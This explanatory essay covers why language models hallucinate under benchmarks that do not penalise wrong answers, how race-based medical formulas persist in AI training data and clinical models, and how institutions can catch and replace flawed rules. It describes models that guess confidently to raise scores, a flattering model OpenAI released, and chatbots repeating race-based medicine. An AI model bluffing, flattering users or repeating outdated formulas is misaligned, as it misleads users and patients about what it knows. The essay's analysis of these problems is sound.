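Language models often give plausible but false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns patterns from a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but often doesn't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on how popular tests are scored.

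Most benchmarks, the standard tests that AI companies use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score of a guess = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of "I don't know" = 0

So any guess with some chance of being right is better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. With a penalty of k points, a guess is worth p − (1 − p) × k, which is above zero only when p ÷ (1 − p) is greater than k. To discourage guesses below a confidence level t, the penalty should therefore be:

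k = t ÷ (1 − t)

This is the same calculation that sets the threshold for an operation, with k in place of the ratio of harm to benefit. A test that deducts nothing for a false answer scores it as harmless.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets a quarter of them right, for a total of 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

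| Scoring | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 |
| 1 point off per wrong answer (t = 50%) | 60 | 40 |
| 3 points off per wrong answer (t = 75%) | 60 | −20 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions suggested that admitting ignorance might score lower than giving a fair answer that contained falsehoods.

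They argue that adding a separate test for false answers would not be enough, because a company could do well on it and still fall behind on all the others. They want the makers of the main benchmarks to add penalties for false answers and state them in the instructions. Stating the penalties matters because the right penalty depends on the use. Someone trying to identify a tune may want the model's best guess, but someone asking about a drug dose probably doesn't.

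This resembles the lock-in of the banks' standard formula, since a company that trains its model to admit ignorance can score worse than its competitors on the benchmarks they all use. The argument proves that guessing raises scores on these tests, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing in real products the tests cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, so a model could learn to guess confidently even if every benchmark penalised it.

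### What has changed since 2025

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, runs a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions that does penalise wrong answers. It also publishes a hallucination rate for each model, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore describes what a model does when it fails to give the right answer. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If each model failed to answer 40 questions correctly, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers, Carbon four or five, and Argon one or two.

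Companies whose models face the same public benchmarks have thus ended up with very different rates, so the benchmarks don't force anyone to build a model that bluffs. Carbon had a low rate, yet Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that it ranked first on the firm's overall index when it came out in October.

That index now gives companies a modest reason to reduce guessing. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10% of the index is the share of factual questions a model gets right, and 5% is the share of its failures that are not wrong answers. In the 100-question example, the model that admits ignorance would earn 6 + 5 = 11 index points. The guesser would earn 7 + 0 = 7, because all its failures are wrong answers. If a model knows 60% of the answers and never guesses the rest, making one guess would raise its expected total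 only if that guess had more than about a 56% chance of being right.

The difference between Astra's 59% and Argon's 4% is worth 2.75 points on the index. That matters at the top, where Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were one point apart in November. But Astra still ranked second overall, so strong results on other tests can outweigh frequent guessing. Most of the index's other tests still give no credit for admitting ignorance. One of them, HLE-Diamond, prompts models to state their confidence, but the index counts only whether the answer is right.

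Guessing has become less common in OpenAI's models, though not steadily. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, but on a revised set of questions, so guessing may not have increased. OpenAI was therefore still selling a model with a rate of 92% in 2026, after its own researchers had explained the problem in 2025. This suggests that publishing a diagnosis does little by itself, even inside the organisation that made it.

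The best models have also improved on the test's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and runs from −100 to 100. In November 2025, even the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). A year later, Carbon scored 54 on the newer version, which is harder for most models. Part of the improvement comes from greater knowledge rather than less guessing.

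A customer comparing models can easily get the wrong number. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures represented its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI used a different measure from the one on which the same model scored 51%, so its figure and the 51% could both be correct.

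Users also can't easily spot a guess from its wording. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but hedging distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56.

### Abandoned formulas in the training data

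A hospital can delete a race correction from its software, but textbooks, articles and patient records from before the change still contain it, and developers train AI on all of these.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) tested four commercial language models about two years after the kidney task force recommended dropping race. Four doctors helped write the questions, which covered race-based formulas and false beliefs that earlier research had found among medical trainees. According to a summary in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, the models gave race-based answers about lung capacity, skin thickness and kidney function.

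This persistence differs from a laboratory's failure to update its software, because nobody had put the old kidney equation into these models on purpose. They had learned it from decades of text in which the race multiplier was standard and objections to it were recent. A few years of corrected articles will not outnumber the old ones, although later training can teach a model to favor current guidance.

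The 2023 results are out of date because companies have since replaced those models several times. Later studies mostly look at other kinds of racial bias. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, compared models with people on how they rate patients' pain and on false beliefs about biological differences. In *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, three chatbots did not consistently overrepresent Black and Hispanic patients in the cancer cases they described, but two were more likely to associate these patients with substance abuse. *Same child, different risk*, which examines how models explain childhood obesity, describes growing evidence that commercial models reproduce and sometimes amplify demographic biases. These studies support continued concern about racial bias in medical chatbots, but they don't show whether today's models still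 recommend the old formulas.

Models that hospitals train on patient records have a less visible version of the problem. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, analyse four ways in which race correction can enter such a model:

- The records contain values that someone has already corrected for race.
- The model uses race as an input.
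- The model infers race from other inputs.
- Developers build separate models for different races.

In each case, they find that the intuitive remedy does not eliminate the bias, often because past corrections have affected the data.

The kidney multiplier shows why. If two 59-year-old men each have a creatinine level of 3.5, and the hospital has recorded only one of them as Black, both levels stay the same when the laboratory switches equations.

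| | Recorded as Black | Not recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| eGFR on file from the 2009 equation | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| eGFR on file from the 2021 equation | 19.3 | 19.3 |

A developer who wants a race-free model may simply delete the column that records race. But the first man's old result still includes the multiplier, so the model would still treat him as healthier than the second. A model that uses trends would also register a decline in the first man's kidney function and an improvement in the second's, when neither had changed. Deleting race makes these errors harder to repair, because nobody can then tell which results include the multiplier.

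If the hospital kept the creatinine levels, the developer can recalculate every old result with the new equation. Past decisions are harder to correct. Under the old equation, the first man was not yet accruing waiting time for a transplant. A model trained on old records to predict who is ready for the waiting list will learn that patients like him are not, even if none of its inputs uses race, because the decisions in those records were based on the old equation.

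Abdalla and colleagues work through standard scenarios, so they show how the error can persist but not how many hospital models contain it. The risk is probably greatest for models that use long patient histories, because American laboratories applied the multiplier for about two decades.

### Who can put it right

For Facebook and OpenAI, the time to replacement was negligible. Facebook only had to change a number, and OpenAI restored its old model in about a day, whereas laboratories were still switching kidney equations years after the recommendation. The time to decision varied as much as it does in public agencies. Central control let OpenAI act within days, but it also let a few managers at Facebook block a change that the company's own researchers supported. Outsiders could do little about this because Facebook did not publish its weights, and in 2017 it had told a news site that reactions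 counted just "a little more than likes".

The same central control means that a mistake reaches everyone at once. When a hospital keeps an outdated equation, the harm falls on its own patients, and researchers can compare them with patients elsewhere. A change to Facebook's formula affected users in nearly every country, which left no outside group for comparison. A company can create a comparison group by keeping some users on the old version for a while, but that helps only if it measures the right thing. OpenAI compared versions before launching the model that flattered people, and that model did better in the comparison.

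No single company can correct a shared benchmark or decades of medical text. If one developer cleans its copy of the old texts, another can still train on the originals. Benchmarks are easier to change because each has an owner, and the revised index shows that one influential owner can change the incentive without waiting for the others. The old medical texts have no such owner, and correcting them would destroy the record of what doctors used to believe, so developers have to deal with the old formulas in each new model they train.

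## What would catch a wrong objective sooner?

In the lung-test, mortgage and Robodebt cases, institutions took longer to decide to change a flawed rule than they have so far spent changing it. An institution could decide sooner if it tested the rule against a second outcome, ran old and new rules side by side, named someone who must answer critics, or gave the rule an expiry date. Listing everything that depends on the rule and rehearsing how to switch it off would mainly speed up the change. The evidence for all six remedies is thin, and most of it comes from cases where an institution did not use them and things went badly.

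### Testing against a second outcome

The remedy for weak validation is to test the rule against an outcome it was not trained to predict, as researchers did with blood tests in the health-cost study.

Even careful institutions often test a model only against the outcome it was built to predict. List and colleagues describe STORM, a Veterans Affairs score that estimates risks for patients who take prescribed opioids. Staff tested the model on 4.2 million patients, using 2014 data to predict what happened in 2015. The test revealed that rates of missed cases and false alarms differed by race, although race was not an input. But it could not have revealed a wrong target, because it counted the same outcomes that the model predicts. Staff also struggled to interpret the results for small groups, such as American Indian patients or women over 65, despite the large total sample.

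Some businesses get this kind of test in the ordinary course of trading. The property company Zillow started buying houses in 2018 at prices set by its own algorithm. When the market became more volatile in 2021, the algorithm failed to adjust. Warwick Business School reports that Zillow lost an average of $25,000 on every home it sold in the last quarter of that year and wrote off $881 million. Each sale showed what a house was worth, and Zillow lost money when it had overpaid. A hospital that overlooks a sick patient sees no similar loss in its accounts, so it has to look for its errors.

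The institution also has to act on what it finds. Australia's Human Services department found out before Robodebt began that averaging income produced wrong debts, but it went ahead anyway.

### Running two rules at once

A hospital can have its software calculate both the old and the new score, show staff only one, and store the other. This produces evidence for comparing the two. It also makes the hospital less likely to keep the old score by default, because the new one is already installed when the hospital decides whether to switch.

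A hospital comparing an old rule with a new one needs to pay for follow-up only on the patients for whom the two rules give different decisions. Suppose they agree on 9,700 of 10,000 patients. If the new rule proves right about 180 of the other 300 and the old rule about 120, switching would produce 60 more correct decisions. Two equally good rules would produce a split that uneven less than once in a thousand tries.

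Some Veterans Affairs hospitals did something similar with the lung equations. List and colleagues report that by 2023 these hospitals had switched to the race-neutral equation but kept collecting race-specific results to see how the change affected their patients. The national office was comparing the two equations on data from the whole system and planned to ask veterans' opinions in focus groups. Such a comparison shows which patients' readings would change, but not which reading is right. Running two rules can also become a respectable way to avoid choosing between them. This comparison had no published end date, and in 2024 the department paused the changeover.

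### Someone who has to answer

The managing director of credit policy at Moody's sat on a committee that should have discussed falling standards in mortgage lending. He told a federal inquiry that the subject never came up, and called it "the elephant sitting on the table."

The American Medical Association's disability guide shows that regular revision isn't enough to correct a flawed rule. Critics objected long ago that a breathing test is a poor measure of whether someone can do a particular job. According to Khazanchi and colleagues, every later edition, including the one published in 2024, failed to address this criticism. An internal committee of the association published similar criticisms in 2000, but the committee no longer existed when the next edition came out in 2001.

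An institution could name one person to keep a public list of serious criticisms and reply to each within, say, 90 days. The reply would accept the criticism, reject it with evidence, or name the study that will settle it and its end date. Because the list is public, anyone could see when a reply was overdue. The researchers who studied Moody's recommend making one person responsible for a model, someone with experience in both data science and the field where staff use it.

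The rule's owner needs real authority. City staff in the letter trials valued managers' support more than reminders, so a reminder to a junior analyst will probably achieve little. Owners also tend to defend their rules, and their replies can fail to address the objection, as UnitedHealth's defence of the health-cost score did. Someone else should therefore judge whether a reply answers the objection.

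### Expiry dates

An expiry date counters the tendency of rules to stay in place by default, because the institution must act to keep them. But the date puts no pressure on the institution if nobody can do without the rule. Hospitals would keep estimating kidney function even if a committee failed to renew the equation, and the committee knows this. An expiry date works only if there is an acceptable fallback, such as a simpler formula or a human decision.

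Renewal can also become the default. Legislatures often renew expiring laws with little debate, and a busy committee can do the same with a formula. Reviewers might favor the existing rule less if they had to compare it with at least one alternative without being told which one is current, though nobody has shown that this works for institutional rules.

Deadlines also slip, as the mortgage regulator's did for the new credit scores. An expiry date isn't binding if the rule's owner can postpone it alone.

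### Knowing what depends on the rule, and how to stop it

Path dependence is harder to deal with when nobody knows what has come to depend on a rule. To find out where the disability guide's lung ratings applied, Khazanchi and colleagues had to search each state's laws, regulations, court decisions and compensation documents. Only four states had their own lung rating system that overrode the guide. Another eleven had no specific rating schedule but had laws or precedents that supported using the guide.

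An owner who kept such a list from the start would know whom to warn, which software to update and which laws prevented a change. The list would not reduce the number of dependants, and in Johnson and colleagues' 40 cases, having more dependants made algorithms harder to drop. Lists also go out of date and miss people who copied the formula without telling anyone. Opponents of change could cite a long list as an argument against it.

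A rehearsal can show which of those dependants matter. On a chosen day, staff turn the score off, use the fallback and record what goes wrong. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model quickly because it still had the previous version. The Dutch probation service had not prepared working arrangements for a pause in OxRec, and a rehearsal would have forced it to.

Being able to stop using a flawed rule doesn't help if the institution is unwilling to. Facebook could have changed its weight for angry reactions at any time. Ending a rule also doesn't help the people it has already harmed, so an institution should keep the original measurements it would need to correct their cases. Transplant centres could restore lost waiting time only for patients whose old test results they could find.

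### A review plan written before launch

Suppose a hospital is about to launch an AI system that predicts each patient's risk of an avoidable hospital stay in the next year. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk will get extra help from nurses. Some doctors worry that people in group B are less likely to go to hospital when they are ill, which would make their predicted risk too low. Before the launch on 1 March, the hospital writes down the following plan.

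| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the patients whose health most needs attention |
| Measure | Share of patients with poorly controlled diabetes, blood pressure or kidney disease, from new tests |
| Sample | 400 patients picked at random from each group, all with scores just below the cut-off |
| Trigger | The share is at least 5 percentage points higher in group B |
| Results due | 30 September |
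| Decision due | 30 November |
| Owner | The chief medical officer, by name |
| If there is no decision | The ranking stops, and doctors refer patients instead |

The hospital samples patients below the cut-off because the nurses' help would change the health of patients above it. It pays for new tests because people who rarely see a doctor have few results on file, and the system may be missing these people.

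It sets the trigger at 5 points even though it mainly wants to catch gaps of 10, because a sample can understate the true gap. If 30% of group A have a poorly controlled illness, the plan performs like this:

| Patients tested in each group | Chance of a false alarm when there is no gap | Chance of catching a gap of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 77% |
| 200 | 14% | 85% |
| 400 | 6% | 93% |

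In September the tests find poorly controlled illness in 120 of the 400 patients from group A (30%) and 164 of the 400 from group B (41%). The 11-point gap is above the trigger, so the chief medical officer has until 30 November to change the target, change how the hospital uses the ranking, or publish a reason for keeping both as they are. The officer can choose any of the three, but because the plan set the trigger in advance, no one can decide in October that an 11-point gap is unimportant.

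The fallback, doctors' referrals, also needs checking. In the health-cost study, doctors did little to correct the score's choices, so their referrals might not be any fairer. The plan can also detect only problems in what it measures. Blood tests, for example, would not show that the ranking overlooks people with depression.

A lender that ranks applicants has to pay more to learn the same thing. To find out how refused applicants would have repaid, it could lend to a random 300 of those just below its cut-off. If each borrows $5,000, 6% default and the lender loses 60% of each defaulted loan, it loses $3,000 on each of 18 loans. The test then costs $54,000, minus the interest the other borrowers pay. Courts can't run such a test as easily, because they would have to release a random sample of the defendants they consider dangerous.

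### Bank guidance on models

American banks have had formal guidance on reviewing their models since 2011, usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. In it, regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year and to subject it to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent and influential enough to get it changed. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). They also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit-scoring models, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

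The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and includes versions of several of the six remedies. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, keeping an inventory of models, and making clear who is responsible for each stage. But it leaves the timing of reviews to the bank, and it states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, adds that the new guidance drops explicit expectations of bank boards.

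One argument for the lighter approach is that a heavy duty to review can itself help a flawed rule survive. If every replacement needs a long validation, a bank may decide to keep the old model. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that regulators worried about bad models under the old guidance, and that under the new guidance they also recognise the risk of not using models.

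The guidance also has gaps that matter for embedded rules. Its definition of a "model" excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would probably not cover a bank that divided a customer's annual income by 26, as Robodebt did. The guidance also defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, which gives a bank little reason to look for good applicants it wrongly refused.

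Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2011 guidance led banks to drop flawed models sooner. Mortgage lenders kept using Classic FICO after the guidance was issued, but requiring each bank to review its own models does little to change a standard they all share.

The April guidance does not cover generative AI, or AI agents that can act for a bank. On 4 November the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI.) According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may, but does not have to, name an owner for each use, record before launch what would lead it to suspend the system, and test the suspension.

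The framework does avoid one mistake in the April guidance, because it grades systems by potential harm rather than complexity. OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafts. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and documents that examiners may use.

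### Discrimination rules in health care

Since May 2025, a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required US hospitals and clinicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination from the tools that support decisions about patients. Khazanchi and colleagues thought providers still using race-based lung equations after that date might be breaking the rule, but warned that nobody knew how the administration would enforce it. There is still little evidence of the rule's effect.

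The federal health department has since narrowed a related protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The department's regulations used to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. On 23 July 2026, the department announced that it was ending liability for disparate impact (HHS, 2026). It issued the new rule with immediate effect and without first asking for public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

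The Justice Department had made a similar change in December 2025, arguing that regulations going beyond intentional discrimination raised serious legal and constitutional concerns (Federal Register, 2025). Paula Stannard, who runs the health department's civil rights office, said the department would not pressure doctors or hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic" (Lucas, 2026, *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights*).

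The Title VI change does not repeal the duty on decision tools, which rests on a different law. But the same office enforces both, so vigorous enforcement of the duty now looks less likely. The change also affects some flawed rules more than others. A race correction explicitly treats patients differently by race, so a ban on intentional discrimination might still cover it. The health-cost score had no race input and its makers apparently intended no harm, which is the kind of case that disparate impact covered. Hospitals now have less legal reason to look for such gaps, but also less legal risk if they find one.

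### Europe's exemption for systems already in use

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires measures such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including many that score people for credit or public benefits. It generally exempts systems already in use when the requirements begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Under the 2024 text, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Amendments in 2026 postponed the start of these requirements, which gives developers longer to bring systems into use under the exemption. It is too early to measure what the requirements achieve.

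The exemption reasonably spares companies from rebuilding every old system at once, but it also gives them a reason to leave those systems unchanged. A lender that discovers its score predicts the wrong thing may have to redesign it, and the redesign could trigger the full set of duties, which the lender would avoid by keeping the wrong target. A fixed date for every system, like the one for public authorities, doesn't create this incentive.

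### How much review is enough?

Reviews cost money, and so do the changes that follow. Staff have to learn new cut-offs, and old results stop being comparable with new ones.

Suppose a review costs $50,000, and each year a rule has a 10% chance of developing a serious flaw, such as an outdated proxy. The flaw does $200,000 of harm a year until the next review finds it, which on average takes half the time between reviews.

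| Years between reviews | Review cost per year | Expected harm per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |

In this case, a review every two years is about right, and an annual review is no better than one every five years. Rules that can do more harm should be reviewed more often. An urgent criticism should also trigger an immediate review, because scheduled reviews are better suited to rules that gradually get worse than to flaws that are discovered suddenly.

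These figures assume that a review finds the flaw. A review that always ends in approval costs just as much and prevents nothing, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from an effective one. An institution's record offers a rough check. If one in ten of its rules has a flaw worth fixing and its reviews reliably find them, the chance that 20 reviews in a row change nothing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and for 40 reviews it is about 1.5%. An auditor who finds 40 renewals and no changes therefore has good reason to reopen a few of them.
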